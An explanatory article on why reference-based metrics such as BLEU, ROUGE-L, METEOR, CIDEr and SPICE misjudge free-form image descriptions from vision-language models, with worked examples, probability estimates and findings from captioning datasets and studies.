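# Why comparing model answers with human reference captions fails to grade free-form visual descriptions

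## What is being graded, and against what?

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in words. Captions can describe a picture to people who cannot see it and help search engines find it. Most captioning systems today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text as output. A VLM asked to describe a photograph may return one sentence or several paragraphs. Its answer is hard to grade because many different answers would be correct and the photograph does not come with an answer key.

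For most of the field's history, researchers have made an answer key by asking people to describe the same pictures. Each of these human descriptions is a *reference caption*. The text being graded, usually a model's, is the *candidate description*, or candidate. A *reference-based metric* automatically scores the candidate higher the more similar it is to one or more reference captions.

Two good descriptions of the same picture can differ a great deal. *A Hierarchical Approach for Generating Descriptive Image Paragraphs* (Krause, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) includes a photograph of two children in a restaurant. One person described it in ten words: "A boy and girl sitting at a table with doughnuts." Another person, asked for a paragraph, wrote about 130 words. They described the girl's blonde hair, green jacket and pink-frosted doughnut, the boy's black jacket and the finger he is holding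 to his lip, the napkin dispenser between the children, the two adults on the far side of a low brick wall, the ceiling lights and the daylight outside. The two descriptions don't contradict each other. Krause and colleagues gathered paragraphs for 19,551 images, and these averaged 67.5 words, compared with 11.3 for ordinary one-sentence captions.

### Where the reference captions come from

The ten-word caption belongs to Microsoft COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs from the website Flickr that became the field's standard test. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, explain how they gathered the text. They showed each photograph to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them seven instructions:

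- describe all the important parts of the scene
- do not begin with "There is"
- leave out unimportant details
- leave out anything that might have happened earlier or might happen later
- leave out what a person in the picture might say
- do not give people proper names
- write at least eight words

The team collected five independent captions for every image, and 40 for a random 5,000 of the test images because many metrics agree better with human judgement when they have more references. The total was just over a million captions. The team also collected one more caption for each test image and scored it as if a machine had produced it, to measure human performance.

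These instructions set a minimum length and no maximum, but the ban on unimportant details encourages brevity, and each worker had to decide alone which details were unimportant. None of the five COCO captions of the doughnut photograph mentions the green jacket, the napkin dispenser or the brick wall. The caption writers followed their instructions, but a VLM prompted to describe the picture in detail has a different task, so their captions are the wrong standard for scoring its answer. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), a large human comparison of detailed descriptions, calls COCO's captions clearly outdated for evaluating advanced VLMs. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) says that current protocols still largely compare candidates with human references, and that longer captions often lose points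 when compared with COCO's short ones, even when they are richer and better.

### Precision, recall, omission and hallucination

Suppose a model describes the doughnut photograph as "A blonde girl in a green jacket eats a pink doughnut next to a boy with a milkshake." The sentence contains six statements: a girl is eating a doughnut, a boy is next to her, her hair is blonde, her jacket is green, the doughnut is pink, and the boy has a milkshake. If the long paragraph is accurate and there is no milkshake in the picture, the first five statements are true and the milkshake is a *hallucination*, something a description asserts that is not in the image.

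*Precision* is the share of the candidate's content that is correct. Here it is five out of six when measured against the image. A reference-based metric doesn't have access to the image, so it can only check each statement against the reference captions. The five COCO captions support two of the six statements, the girl eating and the boy beside her, so precision against the references is two out of six. This measure counts the green jacket and the milkshake equally as errors.

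*Recall* is the share of the content a description should include that the candidate covers. If the content of the five captions is the girl, the boy, the doughnuts, the eating, the table and the restaurant, the candidate covers four of six items, so its recall against the references is four sixths. Recall against the image is harder to measure because someone must first decide which of the many visible things matter. An *omission* is something visible and relevant that a description leaves out. Most people would probably count a failure to mention the table as an omission, but few would count a failure to mention the ceiling lights.

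In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) had people score captions from 1 to 5 for precision and recall. To judge recall, they suggest asking what picture the caption would lead a reader to imagine. If many very different pictures would fit, recall is low. For example, "there is something on something" earns 5 for precision and 1 for recall. They treat the two qualities as a trade-off, since a writer can avoid every error by saying almost nothing, while each added detail could be wrong. Graders may also care about other qualities. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey of metrics, adds fluency, attention to the most salient parts of the picture, and a balance between detail and conciseness.

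### How reference scoring became standard

Comparison with references came to image captioning from machine translation. Developers changed their translation systems daily, but human evaluation took weeks or months and had to be repeated for each new version. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM (2002) proposed commissioning good human translations of a test set once, then having a program count how many *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words) each machine translation shared with them. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. On five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people, the scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges. They also suggested that the method could be adapted to summarisation and similar tasks.

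Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set, and that scores for single sentences will often be off. For example, a system that produces "East Asian economy" loses heavily if every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out between systems, given references by several translators with different styles. The premise also suits translation better than it suits pictures. A source sentence largely settles what its translation must contain, so good translations differ mainly in wording, whereas two people describing a photograph may choose different things to write about.

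The convenience carried over without trouble. Once the references exist, scoring another model takes almost no effort, and the same program with the same references always gives the same score for the same captions. Chen and colleagues built a public evaluation server for COCO that worked this way. Teams uploaded their candidate captions, and the server computed several metrics with one fixed implementation. The test references stayed private so that nobody could tune a system to them. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues warned that automatic metrics do not always correspond to human judgement. They hoped to run human evaluations every year, partly to find out whether new systems were improving or merely overfitting to a metric.

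Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, counted how the field went on to measure itself. They searched 15 major publication venues in language processing, computer vision and machine learning for titles containing "caption" or "description", and kept 314 papers with experiments on English image captioning, up to 2024. Most of this work, they note, aims at descriptions that could replace the picture, unlike a newspaper caption, which adds to it. The papers used 71 different automatic metrics, but since 2015 five have far outstripped the rest:

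| Metric | Origin | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | machine translation | n-grams of the candidate that also occur in the references |
| ROUGE | summarisation | n-grams or word sequences of the references that also occur in the candidate |
| METEOR | machine translation | matching words, including synonyms and other forms of the same word |
| CIDEr | image captioning | shared n-grams, with more weight on those that are rare across the dataset |
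| SPICE | image captioning | objects, attributes and relations that a program extracts from both texts |

None of the five dominant metrics takes the picture as input, and four of them work by matching words. Since 2019 the average paper has reported between four and five metrics, but this overlap makes the evidence less varied than the number suggests. Other metrics have become more common in recent years.

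Human evaluation has declined. Every paper that Berger and colleagues found from 2010 to 2014 included some, but the share fell from 2015, the year after COCO's release. Over the whole period, only 94 of the 314 papers had people judge the output, and six of those reported how well the judges agreed. Berger and colleagues searched by title, which leaves out papers that test captioning as one task among many, as those introducing a general-purpose VLM often do. The counts therefore describe captioning specialists better than they describe model developers at large.

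### How researchers test a metric

A metric is a stand-in for human judgement, so researchers usually test it by comparing the two. They ask people to rate candidate descriptions on a scale, or to pick the better of two descriptions of the same image (a *pairwise comparison*). They then run the metric on the same texts and measure how well the results match. In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) excluded 158 image-caption pairs from one such test because the candidate was itself among the references. For pairwise comparisons, the natural measure is *caption-level agreement*, the share of comparisons in which the metric's result, whether a winner or a tie, matches the human judge's. Cheng and colleagues computed it on more than 6,000 human choices between detailed descriptions, most of them generated by 14 VLMs.

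Someone choosing between models cares less about single captions than about which model is better overall. To test whether a metric ranks models as people do, Cheng and colleagues use *model-level agreement*. They replace every human vote with the metric's choice, recompute the ranking of models, and compare it with the human ranking using a *rank correlation*, which runs from -1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Caption-level agreement does not determine model-level agreement. Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 pictures and prefer A on 60 of them, while a metric differs from them on 30. If 15 of its errors count against each model, the metric still has A ahead by 60 to 40. If all 30 count against A, B wins by 70 to 30. Caption-level agreement is 70% in both cases, but the ranking is reversed in the second.

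### Three ways a score can fail

A candidate can lose points for a true statement because no reference contains it. Berger and colleagues give the example of a candidate that accurately mentions a blanket that none of the reference writers included. Polos, a metric that uses the references, scored it low, while BLIP2Score, which compares the text with the image directly, scored it high. People tend to rate such captions somewhere in the middle, since they are accurate but describe things people would not have chosen to mention. Some deduction may therefore be fair, but a metric that uses only the references cannot determine how much, because it has no way to distinguish a real blanket that the references omit from an invented one.

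A false statement can also pass because it resembles the references. "Two children sitting at a table eating pizza" is wrong about the doughnut photograph, but seven of its eight words occur in the COCO captions. Only three of the twelve words in the accurate statement "The boy in the black jacket holds a finger to his lips" occur there. The references themselves are not always reliable either. Three of the five captions describe both children as eating, but the writer of the long paragraph noted that the boy was not. A model that copied one of those three captions would repeat its mistake and still match a reference perfectly.

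Finally, a metric can rank models in the wrong order. Errors on single captions need not cause this if they fall evenly on all the models, as the inventors of BLEU expected. They fall unevenly when some models write at length and others briefly, or when only some have learned the phrasing of the reference writers. An early case came from the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, in which 15 systems competed alongside a set of human captions. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016), which describes a joint winner, reports that BLEU ranked the human captions 13th of the 16 entries, CIDEr ranked them sixth, and METEOR, which did best, ranked them third. Human judges found 63.8% of the human captions at least as good as a reference caption written by another person, against 27.3% for the winning system from Google. Six years later the human captions stood 250th on the COCO leaderboard,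 although the raters of Kasai and colleagues still scored them above all four of the strong models in their test.

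## Why do two accurate descriptions of one picture differ?

People could say far more true things about an ordinary photograph than anyone would write down. In *Some Objects Are More Equal Than Others*, Spain and Perona showed people 97 photographs of everyday North American scenes and asked them to name ten objects in each picture they saw. The 25 people who saw each picture named dozens of different objects between them, most of which were named by fewer than five people. Two people's lists for the same picture typically shared only about two thirds of their objects.

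A sentence leaves more room for choice than a list, because the writer also chooses which attributes and relations to mention and how to word them. Berger and colleagues print a photograph with several valid captions that share no content words, so any overlap is limited to words such as "the" and "of". They suggest that one caption would suit Lego's Instagram account and another a travel guide.

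### What people mention and what they leave out

Spain and Perona define an object's *importance* as the probability that a viewer names it first. They model naming as drawing balls from an urn without replacement, where each ball is an object and more important objects are bigger balls. They estimated the sizes from people's lists, then tried to predict them without using what the object is. The predictions relied on measurements of the picture, such as how close an object is to the centre and how much it stands out. They were much better than chance but worse than people's own lists. Berg et al. (2012), in *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*, consider meaning as well as composition. Their factors include the kind of object or scene, and how likely an object is to have a given attribute or to appear in a given setting.

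Viewers sometimes fail to mention a prominent object. In many of the photographs composed around a central object, 10% to 30% of viewers never named that object, while the rest named it early. Spain and Perona suspect that some viewers found it too obvious to list.

People also leave out what is typical. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) shows a yellow Vespa scooter that people described as yellow and a bunch of yellow bananas that they did not, since readers expect bananas to be yellow. The paper distinguishes whether something is in a picture from whether it is worth mentioning, which a caption does not separate. COCO has both object labels and captions for each photograph, so Misra and colleagues could measure how often 73 kinds of object were present but not mentioned. In the worst case, the captions mentioned the object only about half as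 often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized.

How much writers differ also depends on the picture. *Image Specificity* (Jas and Parikh, 2015) contrasts pictures that people describe similarly, such as one of passengers queuing for a train, with pictures that people describe in varied ways. In *Describing Images Fast and Slow*, Takmaz, Pezzelle and Fernández (2024) analysed spoken Dutch descriptions of 307 COCO photographs, with about 15 speakers for each. The number of different nouns that speakers used first averaged 6.45 per photograph and ranged from 1 to 13. It was 11 for a crowded waterfront scene, where some speakers began with the pier and others with a street, a tourist spot or the entrance to an aquarium. One speaker called it a busy pier, while another mentioned an aquarium on the right where visitors could touch the fish.

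### Purpose and context

Two accurate texts about the same picture can differ because they serve different purposes. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a *description*, which replaces a picture for someone who cannot see it, from a *caption*, which accompanies a picture the reader can see. Their example is a photograph in Wikipedia's article on bananas. Its description, hidden in the page for screen-reading software, says that it is a grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas. The caption printed below it says that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety. Both texts are accurate and suit their purpose, but neither could replace the other. Most captioning research uses "caption" for both kinds. In Kreiss and colleagues' terms, COCO's captions are descriptions, because the writers had only the picture to work from.

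Kreiss and colleagues collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that each had a description and a caption. The descriptions often contained phrases such as "white shirt" and "dark hair", while the captions contained many names, such as "San Francisco". For 300 of the images, the team asked people how useful a text would be for imagining the picture, and how much information it gave them beyond what the picture shows. The original descriptions scored higher on the first question and the original captions on the second. Which text is better therefore depends on the question, even when the picture and raters are the same.

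The same picture can need different descriptions in different contexts, even when the descriptions serve the same purpose. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a park with a gazebo and a sculpture. A sentence about the gazebo's shape and roof helps readers of an article on gazebos but is little help in an article on sculpture. To test the effect of context, the researchers placed each of 18 photographs in three Wikipedia articles and had people write descriptions with no guidance on what to include. Sixteen blind and low-vision readers then rated 68 of the descriptions. Context mattered to these readers, as relevance to the article predicted the overall rating just as strongly as how well they could imagine the picture, with coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42. Reference captions can reflect context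 if their writers see the article, but COCO's writers saw each photograph on its own.

### Instructions to writers

COCO's instructions tell writers to leave out unimportant details but do not mention a reader or a purpose. Other datasets give different instructions. Writers for Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 photographs from around the world with captions in 36 languages, had to imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired friend. They started with the most salient object, then covered its main relation, activity and attributes, and finally the setting. They could make reasonable assumptions, such as calling a group of adults and children "families". The rules for STAIR Captions, a Japanese set written for the COCO photographs, allowed only one sentence about what was visible, with no emotions or opinions, so a careful writer might avoid "families".

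*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) collected expert descriptions of 1,750 works from the US National Gallery of Art. The descriptions average 251 words, more than 20 times the length of an ordinary one-sentence caption. The gallery's guidelines for accessible descriptions suggest likening colours to temperatures and explaining what makes an ambiguous part of a work ambiguous.

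Instructions can also have unintended effects. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) suggest in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* that paid writers who face a dull picture look for something to mention because too general a description might be rejected. A reference caption may therefore include a detail because the writer had to write something.

### Language and culture

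Van Miltenburg and colleagues compared Dutch, English and German captions of the same photographs. One shows a man beside a pond in the Tuileries Garden in Paris. Three Dutch writers mentioned the location or a landmark, and one of them named the park. None of the German or American writers identified it, and one American took it for the Washington Monument. The English and German captions were more general. Two of the English ones, for example, mention a white sweatshirt or hoodie, a chair, and a pond or fountain. The researchers conclude that captions do not simply record what is relevant in a picture, because people who don't recognise something write about what they do know. They also cite earlier research in which English-language writers described a woman as Asian, while Chinese writers described her as middle-aged.

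In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) measured such choices across 31 of the languages in Crossmodal-3600. For each kind of thing, they calculated how often captions mentioned it when it was in the picture. Some preferences were common to all the languages. On average, captions mentioned animals 69% of the time, food 67% and people 66%, but bags only 11% and jewellery 7%. Mentions of the sky varied most between languages, followed by plants and mountains. Captions in languages spoken near one another were somewhat more alike in what they mentioned, though the correlation was weak (0.34).

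With only two writers per language, a difference between two languages could come from the individual writers. Berger and Ponti therefore compared English and Japanese on COCO and STAIR Captions, which have about five captions per photograph and far more writers. The Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as the English ones, while the English captions mentioned pens and other writing implements about twice as often. The English and Japanese writers had different instructions, which may explain part of the gap. However, Crossmodal-3600 used the same guidelines for all its languages, and its gap in mentions of clothing was nearly fourfold. Because the two datasets have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it more likely that English and Japanese writers do differ in what they tend to mention.

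In all the languages, writers mostly chose words of middling generality, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "armchair". But *When More Words Say Less* (2026) reports that people tended to prefer descriptions perceived as more specific, beyond what length could explain, although the result fell just short of statistical significance in one of three comparisons. A VLM that writes "armchair" where all the references have "chair" may therefore please its readers even though it matches the references less closely.

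### How often would five references miss a true detail?

To estimate how much these choices affect scoring, suppose that each of five reference writers mentions a certain true detail with probability p, independently of the others. All five omit it with probability (1 − p)^5, so at least one reference includes it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. That is 41% if one writer in ten would mention the detail (p = 0.1) and about 10% if one in fifty would (p = 0.02). If a candidate has 20 true details of the one-in-ten kind, about 12 of them would appear in none of the references.

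Chen and colleagues tested a similar model on single words in COCO captions. They assumed that a writer uses a word with probability p when the corresponding thing is in the picture, and never otherwise. They then compared an additional human caption with the existing references. Under this model, recall should equal p regardless of the number of references. Precision against k references should be pk / (pk + (1 − p)^k), where each correct use counts once for every reference that contains the word. For p = 0.1 and five references, precision is only 46%, even though the model assumes that writers are never wrong. The real captions followed the predicted curve closely but not perfectly. When Chen and colleagues reduced the number of references from four to one, recall stayed the same and precision fell, as the model predicts.

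The same reasoning shows how much a detail's absence from the references should count against a candidate. Suppose that 10% of a candidate's details are false and that no reference contains a false detail. The last column of the table shows how the chance that a detail is false changes from 10% when none of the five references contains it.

| Chance that one writer would mention the detail if it were true | Chance that at least one of five references contains it if it is true | Chance that it is false if all five lack it |
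|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 78% |
| 10% | 41% | 16% |
| 2% | 10% | 11% |

A detail's absence from the reference captions is strong evidence of error only if many people would have mentioned it. In Chen and colleagues' data, people mentioned elephants very consistently, so a candidate caption that mentions an elephant is probably wrong if none of the references do. For minor details, absence is weak evidence. If one person in ten would have mentioned the blanket in Berger and colleagues' example, five writers would all have left it out 59% of the time, so its absence from their captions would be better evidence that few people consider it important than that it isn't there.

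### Where the independence assumption fails

The probability p varies between pictures. Misra and colleagues show one photograph in which people mentioned a bicycle and another in which they did not, although both contained one. Suppose half of all writers would mention the bicycle in one photograph out of five, and nobody would in the other four. The average is still 10%, but at least one of five references would mention the bicycle in only 19% of the photographs, compared with 41% under the simple model. Whenever p varies in this way, the simple model overstates how often references include a true detail.

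Writers who share a language, a culture and a set of instructions tend to omit the same things. If no writer thinks a banana's yellow colour is worth mentioning, five captions are no more likely than one to include it. Misra and colleagues point out that many machine-learning methods for training on imperfect labels assume that omissions occur at random, whereas people's omissions follow patterns.

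Choices within a single description depend on one another too. Spain and Perona give the example of a photograph of Batman and Robin in which viewers always name Robin second, so his place in the list depends on Batman's. This dependence does not affect the calculation for a single detail, but it means the probabilities for several details cannot simply be multiplied together.

Finally, writers can share a mistake or a guess. Dutch, English and German writers all suggested that an older woman in one of van Miltenburg and colleagues' photographs was a grandmother, though nobody could tell this from the picture alone. As with the mistaken doughnut captions, a model answer that repeated the guess would still match the references.

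## How do word-overlap scores work, and where do they go wrong?

Suppose a photograph shows a brown puppy running on a beach, and its only reference caption is "a brown dog is running on the beach". Three models describe it:

- "a brown cat is running on the beach" (false)
- "a brown dog runs on the beach" (true)
- "a puppy sprints along the sand" (true)

All five dominant metrics score the cat sentence higher than the puppy sentence, and three score it higher than both true sentences. Each metric counts what the candidate and the reference have in common, then compares that count with the length or content of the two texts. The metrics differ in what they count and in how they handle length and multiple references.

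### BLEU

BLEU is built on n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the references. Papineni and colleagues capped the number of times an n-gram can count at the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference. Without the cap, "the the the the the the the" would have perfect precision against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the precision is 2/7. BLEU-4, the usual version, takes the precisions for runs of one to four words, p₁ to p₄, and combines them in a geometric mean:

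BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the candidate is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the candidate's length and r is the length of the closest reference. It is needed because even a two-word candidate such as "of the" can have perfect precision.

BLEU uses the brevity penalty in place of recall, which Papineni and colleagues left out because different translators choose different words for the same thing. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" has the best recall because it contains every reference word, but it is a worse translation than any of the references. BLEU therefore gives a high score to a candidate made up mostly of phrases from the references, provided it isn't too short.

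The one wrong word in the cat sentence causes mismatches in one of its eight words, two of its seven pairs, three of its six triples and three of its five runs of four. The precisions are therefore 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and their product is 1/8. Because the candidate and reference are the same length, the score is the fourth root of that product, about 0.59.

The puppy sentence shares only "a" and "the" with the reference. None of its word pairs match, so p₂ is zero, which makes the whole score zero. "A brown dog runs on the beach" also scores zero, because replacing "is running" with "runs" leaves no matching four-word sequence, even though six of its seven words match.

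BLEU is meant to score a whole test set. A program adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before dividing, so a zero for one sentence doesn't make the whole score zero. Papineni and colleagues expected zero precision to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. But the cat sentence still helps the score more than the puppy sentence. It contributes five matching pairs, three triples and two runs of four, while the puppy sentence contributes none of these and still adds to the totals. A model that often writes sentences like the puppy one would score lower than a model that copies the reference writers' phrasing and gets the animal wrong.

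### ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing other words in between. Recall R is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision P is the same length divided by that of the candidate. Chen and colleagues give the version on the COCO server as

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P), with β = 1.2

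A β above 1 favours recall, so ROUGE-L mainly rewards an answer for containing more of the reference's words in the same order. When there are several references, it uses the highest recall and the highest precision, even if they come from different references.

The cat sentence gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.88 because it shares the seven-word sequence "a brown … is running on the beach" with the reference. The true sentence with "runs" shares six words and scores 0.79, and the puppy sentence scores 0.28. ROUGE-L avoids BLEU's zeros, but a wrong noun lowers the score no more than a wrong article does.

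Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to correct several weaknesses of BLEU, including its lack of recall and the way one zero precision wipes out a sentence's score. Their metric pairs each word of the candidate with at most one word of the reference. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "runs" and "running", and then synonyms listed in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with a shared meaning. P and R are the shares of the candidate's and the reference's words that have a partner. The score is

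METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

The first factor in METEOR's score is an average of precision and recall that puts most of the weight on recall. The second lowers the score when the matched words are scattered across many chunks. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, so a perfect copy has one chunk. If there are several references, METEOR uses the one that gives the best score.

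This corrects one of the errors. All seven words of "a brown dog runs on the beach" are matched, in two chunks, and the sentence scores 0.88. In the cat sentence, seven of the eight words are matched, also in two chunks, and it scores 0.86. The true sentence now scores slightly higher.

The puppy sentence gains little because words count as synonyms only if they belong to the same WordNet set, as "couch" and "sofa" do. A puppy is a kind of dog and sprinting is a kind of running, so neither pair qualifies. With only "a" and "the" matched, the sentence scores 0.13. Matching "on" with "along" as well would raise the score only to 0.33.

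*Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes a later version, METEOR 1.5, with two changes that affect the example. For English, content words have three times the weight of function words such as "the", so naming the wrong animal lowers the score more. A stem match also earns only 0.6 of the credit for an identical word, and a synonym 0.8. The cat sentence scores 0.43 under this formula and the "runs" sentence 0.46, so the gap remains small.

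The later version of METEOR can also match phrases from a paraphrase table, which a program builds by finding English phrases that translate the same foreign phrase. "Puppy" could match "dog" this way if translators had used both for one foreign word often enough. Whether METEOR matches a true paraphrase therefore depends on what is in its word lists and translation data.

### CIDEr

BLEU and METEOR were meant to measure translation quality, whereas Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed *CIDEr* to measure how closely a sentence resembles the way most people describe the picture. They noted that people often don't prefer the most typical description. To test the metric, they showed raters a reference and two candidates, without the picture, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. A metric can do well on this test without measuring whether a description is true.

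CIDEr gives each n-gram a weight known as TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight = (share of the text's n-grams) × log(number of images / number of images with the n-gram in a reference)

A word that occurs in the references of every image has a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. A word that occurs in the references of one image in a hundred has a logarithm of about 4.6. The weights for a text form a long list of numbers, or vector, and CIDEr measures how closely the candidate's vector points in the same direction as each reference's (their *cosine similarity*). For n-grams of length n and m references,

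CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σⱼ g(c)·g(sⱼ) / (‖g(c)‖ × ‖g(sⱼ)‖)

where g(c) is the vector of the candidate, g(sⱼ) is that of the jth reference, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The final score is the average over n from 1 to 4. CIDEr rewards distinctive phrases that many of the references share.

Adding references raises BLEU more than CIDEr, because BLEU counts a phrase that occurs in any one reference, while CIDEr averages over all of them. For the extra human captions that Chen and colleagues collected, BLEU-4 was 0.217 against five references and 0.471 against 40. CIDEr-D, the variant on the COCO server, rose only from 0.854 to 0.910. BLEU scores from tests with different numbers of references are therefore not comparable.

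CIDEr-D is the result of three changes that Vedantam and colleagues made to stop developers from gaming the metric:

- It does not reduce words to their stems, so a model has to use the right form of a word.
- It caps repeated n-grams, much as BLEU does.
- It lowers the score when the candidate's length differs from the reference's, since basic CIDEr sometimes gave higher scores to long sentences that repeated likely words.

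The full formula is

CIDEr-Dₙ = (10/m) × Σⱼ e^(−(l(c) − l(sⱼ))² / (2σ²)) × min(g(c), g(sⱼ))·g(sⱼ) / (‖g(c)‖ × ‖g(sⱼ)‖)

where l is length in words and σ is 6. The factor of 10 only changes the scale. A difference of six words multiplies the score by 0.61, 12 words by 0.14 and 24 words by 0.0003. The penalty is the same whether the additional words are repetitions, inventions or accurate details.

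Scores for the beach example depend on the dataset. Suppose "a", "is", "on" and "the" occur in the references of every image, and so have no weight, while all other n-grams have equal weight. The cat sentence then scores 0.59 on basic CIDEr, and the "runs" sentence scores 0.64 because of stemming. On CIDEr-D, the cat sentence scores 5.9 out of 10 and the "runs" sentence 4.3, so the protection against wrong word forms puts the false sentence ahead. The puppy sentence scores zero on both because it shares only zero-weight words with the reference.

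CIDEr is still in use. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, includes the basic CIDEr formula among its metrics for traffic-scene descriptions.

### SPICE

Two COCO captions show the problem that SPICE was designed to solve. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" describe very different pictures but share the five-word sequence "standing on top of a". With the first as the reference, the second has a BLEU-4 score of about 0.42.

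SPICE compares statements rather than n-grams. A program works out the grammar of each caption and converts it into a *scene graph*, a network of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It then breaks the graph into *tuples*, small groups of one, two or three elements. Following the treatment of the girl caption in *SPICE*, the beach reference gives five tuples:

- (dog)
- (beach)
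- (dog, brown)
- (dog, running)
- (dog, on, beach)

With several references, SPICE merges their graphs into one. Precision P is the share of the candidate's tuples that match a reference tuple, recall R is the share of the reference tuples that the candidate matches, and

SPICE = 2PR / (P + R)

Tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or share a WordNet synonym set. Partial matches earn no credit. The paper argues that relations such as "in" and "on" are too common to deserve credit when they connect the wrong objects.

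SPICE therefore rewards a candidate for stating the same facts as the references. The giraffe caption shares no facts with the girl caption, so it scores zero. In the beach example, replacing the dog with a cat leaves (beach) as the only matching tuple, and the false sentence's score falls to 0.20. "A brown dog runs on the beach" produces the same five tuples as the reference and scores 1.

| Candidate | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR (2005) | CIDEr-D (simple case, out of 10) | SPICE |
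|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a brown cat is running on the beach (false) | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 5.9 | 0.20 |
| a brown dog runs on the beach (true) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 4.3 | 1.00 |
| a puppy sprints along the sand (true) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

SPICE still gives the puppy sentence a score of zero because it uses the same kind of synonym matching as METEOR. Details that the references omit also lower the score. The caption "a brown dog with a red collar is running on the wet beach" adds four tuples, for the collar, its colour, the dog wearing it and the beach being wet. Recall is perfect but precision is 5/9, so the score drops from 1 to 0.71, whether the collar is real or invented.

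Merging the graphs also lowers the scores of short captions when there are many references. Of the metrics tested on entries to the 2015 COCO challenge, only SPICE ranked the human captions first, but it gave them just 0.074, against 0.064 for the best model. Each caption was compared with 40 references, and no single sentence can cover most of what 40 people mention. The scores are useful for comparing captions scored against the same references, but they don't measure what share of a description is correct.

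Researchers can break a SPICE score down by type of fact, which they cannot do with the n-gram metrics. On tuples that state how many objects there are, the human captions scored 0.095 and the best of the 2015 models 0.033. On colours, the same model scored slightly higher than people. The breakdown depends on the grammar program reading each caption correctly. SPICE also does not check whether the candidate caption is grammatical, and the paper acknowledges that a model could exploit this by producing the right objects, attributes and relations in poor sentences.

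### Why models outscore people

*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* tests how a caption's style and length affect its metric scores. The paper runs ten specialised captioning models and six general-purpose VLMs on the COCO test images. It prompts each VLM twice, once with "Briefly describe the image" and once with the model's default prompt, such as "What is the content of the image?" For a human baseline, it scores one of each image's five COCO captions, chosen at random, against the other four.

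The table gives a selection of the results. The models date from 2015 to 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the results are useful only for showing how the scores behave. The last column is the CIDEr-D length penalty for a caption of the average length, calculated here for a reference of 10.4 words, the average for the human captions.

| Source of the captions | Average words | CIDEr | Length penalty at that average |
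|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.4 | 87.6 | 1.00 |
| Show and Tell (2015) | 9.1 | 97.2 | 0.98 |
| BLIP-2 | 9.6 | 146.0 | 0.99 |
| InstructBLIP, brief prompt | 10.2 | 142.2 | 1.00 |
| InstructBLIP, default prompt | 43.3 | 2.8 | below 0.001 |
| LLaVA-1.5, brief prompt | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA-1.5, default prompt | 49.5 | 0.3 | below 0.001 |
| IDEFICS-3, brief prompt | 14.2 | 62.2 | 0.82 |
| IDEFICS-3, default prompt | 123.6 | 8.3 | below 0.001 |

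These figures appear to be CIDEr-D scores multiplied by 100, as is common. The human baseline of 87.6 is close to the 0.854 that Chen and colleagues reported, which is 85.4 on this scale. A caption identical to every reference would score 1,000, so even BLIP-2's captions match the references only loosely.

All ten specialized captioning models, even Show and Tell, outscored people on CIDEr, and BLIP-2 did so by 58 points. CIDEr rewards typical phrasing, and one person's caption is less typical than a model's prediction of what people would generally write, so BLIP-2's lead doesn't mean that its captions were better.

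Suppose, for example, that every reference contains one phrase that all the writers use and one detail that only its own writer mentions, all with equal weight. A candidate caption with only the shared phrase has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each reference. Another person's caption with the same phrase scores lower, at 1/2, because it adds a true detail that none of the references mention.

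BLIP-2 had an advantage because the version in the experiment had been fine-tuned on COCO captions and could learn their usual wording and length. METEOR scores followed the same pattern, as people scored 24.1 and the ten specialists scored between 25.0 and 31.7. A high score on either metric can therefore mean that a model has learned to write an average COCO caption.

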